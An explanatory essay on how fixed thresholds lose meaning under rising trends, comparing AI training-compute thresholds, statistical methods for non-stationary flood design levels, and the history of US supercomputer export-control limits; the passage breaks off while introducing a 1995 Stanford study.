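# Fixed Compute and Capability Thresholds for AI Under Rising Trends

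## What a fixed threshold assumes, and what an upward trend does to it

A compute threshold is a rule that attaches duties to an AI model once its developer has used more than a stated amount of computation to train it. The best-known one is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Some laws use 10^26, and several AI companies tie their safeguards to a capability, meaning something a model can do. Each of these thresholds is a stated level of some measured quantity, and a model that passes it becomes subject to a duty, a review or a restriction. Whoever sets the level has to work from the models that exist at the time, and models have changed a great deal since lawmakers set most of these numbers.

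*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that the drafters probably chose the 10^25 threshold to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. It now captures older models too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Anthropic used about 3.4 × 10^25 operations on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that newer Claude models have since replaced. Even the low end of the estimated range, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, very probably fell below the threshold, even though it matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, at what Epoch AI presumes was a fraction of the development cost.

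### What the line measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an earlier paper that shares its main title and one author with the Joint Research Centre study, gives an example. An NVIDIA A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that week would take about 53,000 such chips.

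To estimate training compute, we multiply the number of chips, their peak speed, how long they ran, and the fraction of that speed they achieved, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800 chips. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, and assuming 40% utilisation and two months of training, the total is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. R1's own further training adds to this, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that it was only about a fifth of the whole budget. This arithmetic is rough, but it is enough to make sense of the R1 case.

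Regulators use compute as a proxy for capability or risk. It is a decent proxy. More training compute predictably lowers a model's error at its training task, and real-world abilities tend to follow, though less smoothly. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. Neither is possible with a test of the finished model. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying which models deserve a closer look, with safeguards chosen on the basis of later tests.

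The "frontier" can mean either the models trained with the most compute or the most capable models. A compute threshold can directly identify only the first group, so its usefulness depends on how much the two groups overlap.

A fixed threshold relies on an assumption of stationarity. A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. Suppose the yearly high-water mark of a river is stationary, and a flood wall has a 1% chance this year of an exceedance, an observation above its level. Then the yearly chance will still be 1% thirty years from now. Similarly, a threshold in an AI statute relies on models above the line being about as rare later as they are now, and on a model at the line being about as capable. For AI, both conditions quickly stop holding.

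### Two aims that pull in opposite directions

Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet should be above the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues leave this question open for regulators, and it has two reasonable answers.

A regulator might want to catch every model that reaches a fixed level of capability. If a model that can help with a dangerous task deserves scrutiny today, so does an equally able model in four years, however little compute it took to train. The compute threshold then has to fall over time because algorithmic efficiency is rising, meaning that better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance.

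Or the regulator might want to catch only the few most advanced models of the day, because nobody has seen their abilities before. The threshold then has to rise with the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues favour this aim. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the lower figure would include previous-generation models that they think probably pose no systemic risk. They note that even a regulator who reviewed the threshold every six months would have to allow for a twofold growth in training compute when setting it.

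One objection to raising the threshold over time is that a dangerous capability does not become safe because a bigger model exists. Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities spread to cheaper models, but argue that other regulatory tools should deal with this. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would cover large numbers of legacy systems. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains only set an upper limit on how fast the threshold would need to fall. If defences improve, or society gets used to handling a certain kind of attack, a model of given ability poses less risk than it did, and the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise. So the disagreement depends partly on an empirical question, whether protection keeps pace with the spread of capability. A small regulator may have little choice anyway, because it can evaluate only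 a limited number of models.

### How fast the two lines separate

Suppose the largest training run today uses C0 FLOP, and that the largest run grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has reached C0 × g^t. Setting this equal to a threshold T and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln(T/C0) / ln(g)

The latest published figure for g is 5. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. (Older papers often use 4–5×, the figure that Epoch AI recommended in 2024, and a longer series for AI models in general gives Epoch AI 4.4× a year since 2010. That series covers a different population of models, so its rate shouldn't be swapped for the 5×.)

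With g = 5, a tenfold rise takes ln(10)/ln(5), or about 1.4 years. It takes 1.7 years with g = 4 and 1.3 years with g = 6. At these rates, if a legislature sets its threshold ten times above any existing model, the first model will reach it in less than two years.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough check on it. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5× a year, the largest run would have crossed 10^25 about 2.4 years earlier, in early 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the first models that outside estimates place above 10^25, in March 2023. On the same trend, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but no run of that size is publicly known. Growth may have slowed, or developers may no longer disclose enough for anyone to estimate the total. Because C0 is the largest run that outsiders know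 about, a crossing date computed from it may be too late.

A constant g is also an assumption. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by about 1.4× a year. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, which frontier systems would reach in about 2027. Without that 1.4× contribution, g would fall from 5 to about 3.6 and a tenfold rise would take 1.8 years, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. More chips need bigger data centres, and Epoch AI puts the lead time for a very large one at one to three years.

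Now for the line that falls. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year:

E = C × A(t)

Here C is the compute a developer actually uses and A(t) is the efficiency gain, equal to 1 in the base year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this to adjusting prices for inflation, with compute expressed as, for example, 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency". Suppose efficiency triples every year, in line with Epoch AI's summary that better training techniques and data make models about 3× cheaper to develop each year. After two years A is 9, and a model that took 10^25 FLOP in the base year takes 10^25/9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

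Put the two rates side by side, starting from a single line at 10^25 that serves both aims on the day somebody sets it:

| Years later | Line needed to track a fixed capability (efficiency 3× a year) | Line needed to track the largest runs (growth 5× a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 225 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3,375 |

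Both rates are assumptions, and the efficiency rate is the less certain one, but the general result doesn't depend on their exact values. As long as efficiency and the largest runs both keep growing, the two lines move apart, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 gradually stops serving either aim.

### Four ways a level loses its meaning

The simplest effect of an upward trend is that more and more models pass a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. To forecast the number by the end of 2028, they projected the total compute available for AI and split it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 165 models, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

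Each year also adds more new models to the count than the year before, because of how developers have divided their compute among models of different sizes. In Kumar and Manning's fits, each tenfold step up in model size receives 8 to 12.6 times as much total compute. Since a model ten times larger also uses ten times as much compute, each order of magnitude contains roughly the same number of models. As the largest runs move further above a fixed threshold, there are more orders of magnitude between the two, and each year's releases include models in all of them. A frontier-connected threshold avoids this by covering only models within a set distance of the largest run to date. With that distance set at one order of magnitude, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028.

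These counts are uncertain. The underlying database includes only notable models, so it misses many smaller ones and probably undercounts. The growth rate of total compute, 4.1× a year, is an average of two sources, with weights that Kumar and Manning call subjective. Erben and colleagues projected the same quantity for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, too wide to be much help in deciding how many evaluators to hire. Cheaper hardware, like bigger budgets, increases the number of models that reach the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so the price of any fixed number of operations halves in about 1.7 years and smaller developers become able to afford a model at the threshold. That adds to the regulator's workload without making such a model any more dangerous.

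Falling compute requirements do change what a model at the threshold can do. A model just above 10^25 in 2026 is more capable than one just above it in 2023, and a model with the 2023 capability can now be trained with too little compute for the law to cover it. Writing the threshold in effective compute would fix this in principle, but A(t) is hard to measure. Its value depends on which performance measure is held constant, and there is no agreed choice. Experiments at the scale of the largest models are also prohibitively expensive. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is workable inside a company that has the data, but they advise regulators against using it for now.

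Efficiency gains change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, but compute remains useful for ranking models from the same year. A worse problem arises when capability comes from sources that the training compute count leaves out. Techniques applied after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5× to 20× increase in training compute, by estimates Heim and Koessler cite, while fine-tuning typically takes about 1% of the compute of the main run. Models such as o1 also gain ability by using more compute when they answer a question, which training totals don't include. Erben and colleagues write that if developers kept an old base model and improved it mainly in these ways, compute thresholds would stop working as an early filter. They add that lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because it would cover many more models without reliably catching the strong ones. They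 saw no sign of this shift in 2025, citing the continued growth of training compute. That evidence doesn't quite settle the matter, because compute can keep growing while becoming a poorer guide to which model is more capable.

A regulator could set the threshold on a test of capability itself instead of a proxy such as compute, but a test has a maximum score. A rule might apply to any model that scores 90% or more on a set of 100 questions. At first it covers one or two models. A few years later every serious model scores between 95% and 100%, which researchers call saturation, and the rule covers all of them without showing which is strongest. Chance alone gives a score of 97% a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is hardly different from 99%. The regulator cannot raise the pass mark the way it could multiply a compute figure by ten. It needs a harder test, and somebody then has to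 decide which score on the new test corresponds to 90% on the old one.

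## Flood design levels: testing for a trend and computing exceedance

Engineers choose the height of a flood wall from records of past floods. Their field has probably argued about levels set this way for longer than any other, and it has well-developed methods for testing whether a record contains a trend and calculating how a trend affects the level. *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, a UK government review, found that British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surge all assumed stationarity, meaning that their statistics do not change over time. Mean sea level was the only exception. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates may be biased and the defences may be the wrong height.

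### How engineers estimate a 100-year level

A 100-year flood level has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. The name comes from the return period, the average wait until a flood exceeds the level. When the yearly probability p is constant, the return period is 1/p years. The gaps between such floods vary, and the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%.

Most river records are too short to contain many floods that rare, so engineers fit a distribution to the floods they have and extrapolate. One method uses the largest value of each year. If each year's maximum comes from a large number of independent values with the same distribution, the maxima approximately follow the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

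G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here G(z) is the probability that a year's maximum stays at or below z. The location μ shifts the distribution up or down, the scale σ sets its spread, and the shape ξ controls how quickly the probability of very large values dies away. A positive ξ gives a heavy upper tail, a negative ξ gives a tail with a maximum possible value, and in the limit ξ = 0 the tail decays exponentially (the Gumbel distribution). Setting G(z) = 1 − p and solving for z gives the design level:

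z = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1]

For a river with μ = 460 and σ = 55 cubic metres a second (m³/s), the 100-year level is 713 m³/s if ξ = 0, 781 if ξ = 0.1 and 875 if ξ = 0.2. Kardkasem and Carney (2024), in *Modeling Multiday Extreme Precipitation Across Eastern Australia*, call the shape, ξ, arguably the most important of the three parameters. Its estimate also converges the most slowly as data accumulate, so a 100-year level is uncertain even when the flood distribution isn't changing.

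The other method uses every value above a cut-off u. For a high enough cut-off, the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ)

If an average of λ peaks a year exceed the cut-off u, the level exceeded on average once in T years is u + (σ_u/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]. With three such peaks a year, the 100-year level is the one that 1 in 300 of these peaks exceeds.

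This method extracts more data from the same record, but it requires choosing a cut-off. Acero, Parey and colleagues (2024) explain in *Return level estimations for extreme rainfall over the Iberian Peninsula* that a cut-off that is too high leaves few values and a noisy estimate, while one that is too low lets in ordinary values to which the theory doesn't apply. They compared the two methods on daily rainfall from 76 gauges between 1961 and 2010. For the present-day 20-year level, the methods agreed at almost every gauge. Where they disagreed, Acero and colleagues trusted the cut-off method more, because a season's maximum need not be extreme, and in some seasons the wettest day brought less than 10 mm of rain.

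Large values also tend to occur together, because one storm can last several days. Kardkasem and Carney estimate that days of extreme rain in Brisbane come in clusters of a little over two on average. The generalised Pareto method assumes independent values, so analysts usually keep only one from each cluster. Kardkasem and Carney object that this discards information about runs of wet days, which caused several of eastern Australia's worst floods.

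The return period also has a slightly different meaning in each method. With yearly maxima, it is T, the expected number of years until a year with an exceedance, while with the cut-off method it is A, the average number of years between exceedances. If exceedances arrive independently at a constant rate, a formula that Langbein published in 1949 connects the two: 1/T = 1 − exp(−1/A). An event that happens once a year on average has T = 1.58 years, because some years have more than one and others have none. For rare events, T is only about half a year longer than A, so an average interval of 100 years corresponds to T = 100.5 years.

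### Testing for a trend

All of this assumes that the parameters are constant. Suppose the river's highest flows in ten successive years were 430, 380, 410, 520, 490, 450, 540, 610, 560 and 500 m³/s. The later values look higher, but ten values drawn at random with constant parameters can also seem to rise.

The Mann-Kendall test compares each value with every later one. A pair scores +1 if the later value is larger, −1 if it is smaller and 0 if they are equal, and S is the total:

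S = Σ sgn(x_j − x_i), over all pairs with i < j

The first value, 430, has seven larger values after it and two smaller ones, so it contributes 5. Continuing through the series gives 5 + 8 + 7 + 0 + 3 + 4 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 25. The null hypothesis is that the series has no trend, meaning that the values are independent draws from one distribution and every ordering is equally likely. Under it, S has mean zero and variance

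Var(S) = [n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − Σ t(t − 1)(2t + 5)] / 18

The sum in this formula covers groups of t equal values. This record has no equal values, so the variance is 10 × 9 × 25 / 18 = 125. The test statistic Z is (S − 1)/√Var(S) when S is positive and (S + 1)/√Var(S) when S is negative. Here Z = 24/11.18 = 2.15. We reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level when Z is beyond ±1.96, so this record shows an upward trend. Wei and Xu (2018), in *Warming trend in cold season of the Yangtze River Delta*, used the same test on mean yearly temperatures from 1960 to 2010 and obtained a Z of 4.32.

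The test uses only the order of the values, so it works for skewed data and a single extreme flood can't dominate it. In a short series, however, it detects only strong trends. With ten values, at least 34 of the 45 pairs have to rise for Z to exceed 1.96. The test will usually miss a real but moderate trend, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that the river hasn't changed.

Mann-Kendall doesn't estimate how large the trend is. For that, hydrologists often use the Theil-Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points:

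b = median of (x_j − x_i)/(j − i)

The Theil-Sen slope for the ten floods is 17.5 m³/s a year, close to the 17.6 from ordinary least squares. Mistyping the final 500 as 1,500 would raise the least-squares slope to 72 but the Theil-Sen slope only to 30. A 95% interval based on the ranks of the 45 pairwise slopes runs from about 3 to 34. It excludes the null hypothesis of zero slope, but its upper end is about ten times its lower end. The interval assumes that years are independent, so it is too narrow if high years tend to follow high years.

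Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values to be similar, is the main reason these tests detect trends that aren't there. A wet year leaves the ground and the reservoirs full, which raises the next year's flow, and a few such years in a row look like a trend. If r is the correlation between successive years, a common correction for long series multiplies Var(S) by (1 + r)/(1 − r). With r = 0.3 the factor is 1.86, and an uncorrected test gives false positives about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For the ten floods, this correction lowers Z from 2.15 to 1.57 and a version meant for short series lowers it to 1.75, so the trend is no longer significant under either correction.

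Another option is to subtract r times the previous year's value from each value and test the results for a trend. This also shrinks a true slope b to (1 − r)b, so it can remove part of the trend being tested for. Both corrections depend on knowing r. Once the fitted line is removed, the estimate of r from the ten floods is near zero, but its standard error is about 0.3, so we can't tell whether either correction is needed.

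Sometimes a river changes abruptly, for example when a dam opens upstream. Pettitt's test looks for a step at an unknown date. For each possible break after year k, it compares all the earlier values with all the later ones:

U_k = Σ sgn(x_j − x_i), over i ≤ k and j > k

The test statistic K is the largest absolute value of U_k, with an approximate p-value of 2 exp[−6K²/(n³ + n²)]. The null hypothesis is that all the values come from one distribution. For the ten floods, K is 22, with the break after year six, and the p-value is about 0.14. A break after year three gives 21, so the data hardly distinguish between the two dates. In longer records, a significant result doesn't show that there was a step, because a steady trend also makes the later half higher than the earlier half, and a slow swing in autocorrelated data can give a significant result too.

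The Chow test is for a date that the analyst names in advance, such as the year the dam opened. It fits one regression line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the date, and compares the sums of squared errors:

F = [(R − R1 − R2)/k] / [(R1 + R2)/(n − 2k)]

R is the error of the single line, R1 and R2 are the errors of the two separate lines, and k is the number of coefficients in each line. The null hypothesis is that the same line holds on both sides. An analyst who picks the most promising date after inspecting the data and uses the ordinary critical value will find far too many breaks. The test also requires independent errors, and in a short series each of the two lines is fitted to very few points.

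The likelihood-ratio test works inside the extreme-value model itself. The analyst fits the GEV distribution once with a constant location μ and once with μ(t) = μ0 + μ1 × t, and compares the maximised log-likelihoods ℓ0 and ℓ1:

D = 2(ℓ1 − ℓ0)

The null hypothesis is μ1 = 0. If it is true and the record is long, D follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 rejects it at the 5% level. For simpler arithmetic, we can fit a normal distribution to the ten floods instead of the GEV, which gives D = 8.0. The chi-squared approximation then gives a p-value of 0.5%, but the exact test for the same normal model gives 1.4%. The approximation overstates the evidence when the record is short. Autocorrelation makes this worse, because the likelihood is calculated as if the years were independent.

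Acero and colleagues applied this test at their 76 gauges, allowing linear trends in the parameters, and then extrapolated the 20-year rainfall level to 2020. Allowing trends made the two estimation methods disagree at many more gauges (10 in autumn, 11 in winter and 5 in spring). In most of these cases, the test had found a trend with only one method. When they instead extrapolated trends in the mean and variability of rainfall on all rainy days, the methods disagreed at only one gauge in autumn and one in spring. Extremes are rare, so a trend estimated only from them rests on little data.

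An analyst can also make μ depend on variables other than time. Kardkasem and Carney modelled yearly maxima at 454 Australian stations using distance from the coast, latitude, longitude and an index of the El Niño cycle. Adding the calendar year didn't significantly improve the model. A trend over time may reflect changes in some other variable, and a forecast that extends the trend will be wrong if that variable changes direction.

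### What happens to the 100-year level

Suppose now that the trend is real and the yearly exceedance probability is p_t in year t. The return period can no longer be 1/p, because there is no single p. We can still define it as an expected waiting time, as Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, do. The first exceedance falls in year x if the years before it pass without one and year x has one:

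P(X = x) = p_x × ∏(1 − p_t), over t = 1 to x − 1

The expected value of a waiting time in whole years equals the sum of the probabilities that the wait is longer than 0 years, longer than 1 year, longer than 2 years, and so on. The wait is longer than x years if none of the first x years has an exceedance, so

E[X] = 1 + Σ ∏(1 − p_t), with the sum over x = 1, 2, 3, ... and the product over t = 1 to x

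With constant p this is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + ..., which adds up to 1/p as before.

Suppose the probability of exceedance is 1% in the first year and grows by 3% a year, so that p_t = 0.01 × 1.03^(t−1). The sum begins 1 + 0.99 + 0.980 and comes to 39.3, so the expected wait for a flood that exceeds the wall's 100-year design level is about 39 years. (If the growth starts before the first year, making the first probability 1.03%, the expected wait is 38.7 years.) The return period also depends on when the counting starts. Twenty years later, the yearly probability is 1.8%, and the expected wait from then on is about 28 years.

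Another reasonable definition of the return period is the time until the expected number of exceedances reaches one. This is also 100 years if the annual probability stays at 1%, but it gives a different answer when the probability rises. With 3% annual growth, it is 47 years. Anyone who quotes a return period for a changing river therefore has to state the definition and the starting year.

For a structure with a known lifetime, the more useful number is the probability of at least one exceedance during that lifetime:

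R = 1 − ∏(1 − p_t), over t = 1 to n

| Design life | Risk with a constant 1% | Risk with 3% yearly growth | Yearly probability in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| 30 years | 26.0% | 38.1% | 2.4% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 68.1% | 4.3% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 99.8% | 18.7% |

The trend has little effect on the chance of exceedance over ten years but largely determines it over a hundred. A designer can therefore tolerate an uncertain trend if the structure is temporary or easy to raise, but not if it has to stand for a century.

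A trend of this size is also very hard to detect. For a Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding a high level z is roughly exp[−(z − μ)/σ], so on the example river this probability grows 3% a year if μ rises by only 1.6 m³/s a year. Year-to-year variation has a standard deviation of about 70 m³/s. If years are independent, a straight-line fit has about a one-in-five chance of detecting the trend at the 5% level after 30 years and an even chance after about 45, by which time the yearly probability would have reached 3.7%.

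### The dispute over stationarity

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that climate change had become too large and too widespread for stationarity to remain the default assumption in water planning. They proposed replacing it with non-stationary probability models that planners would use to optimise water systems.

Several hydrologists objected. Lins and Cohn (2011) pointed to long-term persistence, a form of autocorrelation in which wet and dry spells can last for decades. A stationary river with this property can rise steadily for longer than its measured record. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that trends appear throughout longer records but eventually reverse. If an upward trend in a 40-year record is one of these temporary rises, a model that extrapolates it will predict worse than one that ignores it.

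Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) state the objection most fully, in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*. They treat stationarity as a property of a model, not of a river. A non-stationary model has parameters that change as a definite function of time, so an engineer who uses one must know that function, including its future values. A reason to expect the river to change somehow isn't enough. If the mean wanders unpredictably around a fixed value, the correct model is a stationary one with a wider spread. For example, if ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 70 and the wandering mean has one of 30, the total is √(70² + 30²), or about 76, which raises the design level.

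A trend model's extra parameters reduce bias but increase the variance of the estimate, even when the model is correct. Suppose we have 40 independent years of data and want to estimate the mean yearly flood 25 years after the record ends. If there is no trend, the average of the record has a standard error of 0.16 times the year-to-year standard deviation. A fitted line has a standard error of 0.63 times that deviation, because a small error in the slope produces a larger error in the estimate the further the line is extended. The line gives the smaller expected squared error only if the true slope is more than about 0.014 standard deviations a year.

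The trend behind the 3% growth has a slope of 0.023, which is steep enough that an engineer should fit the line. With half that slope, the stationary model would predict better. A 5% significance test on those 40 years would detect the 0.023 trend only about 40% of the time, so it is a poor way to choose between the models. A 40-year record can't reliably distinguish a slope that justifies the trend model from one that doesn't. The choice therefore needs other evidence, which is why the critics insist on a known cause. Training compute would meet that condition more easily than most rivers do, since developers' spending on chips is a known cause of its growth, but knowing the cause doesn't tell us how long the growth will last.

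Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, accept a good deal of this, including that every model needs a stationary random part and that extra parameters add variance. They also say that they never meant engineers to identify a trend from the historical record alone. In their view the cause is already known, because physics implies that a warmer atmosphere changes rainfall, snow and evaporation, even if nobody can yet say by how much on a given river. A test result of no trend may then well be a type II error, meaning that a real trend was missed. The chance of this was 60% for the river in the last example.

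They also answer the suggestion that planners should keep a stationary model and simply allow for more uncertainty. If the spread used for the future is wider than the spread in the past, the distribution has changed over time, which is what non-stationary means. I think they are right, so part of the dispute is about vocabulary. The rest is about how much weight a design should give to a trend that physics predicts but local data can't confirm. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis reply that unreliable climate projections can increase an estimate's bias as well as its variance, which is a real danger when models disagree about whether a region will get wetter or drier.

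Milly and colleagues recommend estimating trends for design from climate theory, models, flow records and expert opinion together, and they reject relying on climate models alone. Where planners can't assign probabilities, they can test a design against extreme scenarios and look for failures they need to avoid in any case. In 2015, Milly and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

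Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would keep the stationary model unless the engineer has reliable information about what is changing, such as records of how much of a river basin has become urban, since paved ground sheds water faster. *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) recommends a stationary model of the future even when the engineer has such information. The engineer first adjusts the old observations to represent future conditions. For example, if new suburbs have raised flood peaks by a tenth since 1980, the engineer would increase the earlier peaks by a tenth and fit an ordinary distribution to the result.

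Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, likewise advise keeping stationary models for real design work and assessing uncertainty in a way that allows for persistence. They warn that the extra uncertainty of a complex model can cancel out what the model was supposed to add. A UK government companion report, *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding*, instead calls for a practical non-stationary method, though one that reduces the uncertainty of estimates from a single site.

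In some places, the choice between a stationary and a non-stationary model matters little. Ganguli and Coulibaly (2017), in *Assessment of Future Changes in Intensity-Duration-Frequency Curves for Southern Ontario*, used three regional climate models to simulate rainfall at eight stations around the 2050s. They fitted both kinds of model and found no significant difference between the resulting design storms at long return periods. But they fitted the stationary model to simulated future rainfall that already included the warming, which is close to what Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend, so the result doesn't show that a stationary model fitted to old data would have done equally well. At most stations, 10-year storms in the simulated future were significantly more intense than those of 1970 to 2010. Ganguli and Coulibaly saw no cause for immediate alarm but recommended updating design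 standards progressively.

The two camps come closest to agreeing on the need to keep measuring. Hirsch (2011), in *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management*, found clusters of rising yearly floods and a cluster of falling ones in long-term records, and concluded that hydrologists need to repeat the analysis as the records grow. Brown (2010), in *The End of Reliability*, argues that the main consequence of losing stationarity is the end of static design. On that view, an engineer who can't know the right height of a flood wall for the next century should focus more on how easily the wall can be raised.

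## US export limits on computer performance: a fixed number revised for decades

The United States has long required licences to export computers above a performance limit to countries it distrusts. Nobody doubted that computers were getting faster, whereas hydrologists argue about whether a river record contains a trend at all. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government instead raised the limit one decision at a time, and by 2002 it was nearly a thousand times higher.

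### What the limit measured and required

Until 2006, the regulations stated the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Unlike training compute, MTOPS measures speed. The figure was "theoretical" because it was calculated from the computer's design. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains that a higher figure meant more raw speed but didn't show how well a computer would run a particular program.

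A company that wanted to sell a computer above the limit had to apply to the Commerce Department for a licence. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy helped review applications, and a licence usually restricted where the buyer could keep the machine and how they could use it. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Western Europe and Japan, in Tier 1, needed no licence, and sales to Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea were essentially prohibited. Most of the argument concerned Tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, so they had to work out which kind of buyer they were dealing with.

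The number of licences that Commerce approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, although GAO cautions that the new limits may not explain the whole drop. Congress then added a second threshold in a November 1997 law, which required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of the four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials also had to visit each machine after export to check that it was where it should be.

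This second threshold soon covered far more machines. In the 21 months to September 1997, exporters sent China 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS without individual licences. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the government approved 1,924 for export to China over a similar period, from November 1997 to August 1999. The second figure counts approvals and includes some licensed machines, but fewer than 4% of all Tier 3 approvals in that period required a licence. By January 2002, Commerce was about 700 inspections behind, partly because China controlled the schedule. A Commerce official also testified that the backlog included computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

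### How fast the limit rose

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the limit back to 1992. From October 1995 onwards, the levels below apply to civilian buyers in Tier 3. The August 2000 revision ended the separate military level.

| Announced | Licence needed above | Basis for the level |
|---|---|---|
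| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Commerce's definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New technology and expanding uses |
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | Forecast of what would be uncontrollable by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Close to eight Pentium III Xeon processors, expected by July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2001 |
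| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Rapid advances in computing |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Servers with 32 Itanium processors, expected in early 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Clusters of ordinary computers already running in China |

Notices in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, confirm the later levels. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (March 2000) gives the level of 20,000, and a notice with the same title from October 2000 gives 28,000. The bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gives 85,000. The level of 190,000 took effect on 3 March 2002 (Federal Register, 2002).

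From October 1995 to January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, or about 1.7× a year. Ordinary processors improved a little more slowly, by 1.5× a year from Intel's 386, introduced in 1985 (about 6 MTOPS), to the Pentium III on sale in October 1999 (1,710 MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which implies that growth after 1999 was about as fast or somewhat slower.

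The limit rose faster than processor speeds because officials also changed their idea of an ordinary computer. The 1999 limit matched a machine with eight processors of 1,750 MTOPS each, and the 2002 limit matched one with 32 processors of 6,500 MTOPS each. The increase to four times as many processors, each 3.7 times as fast, accounts for nearly all of the 15-fold rise between those dates.

The limit also rose very unevenly. It stayed at 7,000 for almost four years, in which time chips improving at 1.5× a year would have become more than four times as fast. The entire 27-fold increase then came within two and a half years.

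This limit served the aim of tracking the leading machines, one of the two aims a threshold can have. A given computer remained as useful for weapons work as before. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By March 2002, a company could send China a computer almost 200 times as fast as that Cray without a licence.

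### Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's two bounds

The 1995 decision relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned. The study tested the premises that must hold for export control to make sense. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), restates them: some important military problems require high-performance computers, some countries of concern are able to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that allow effective control.

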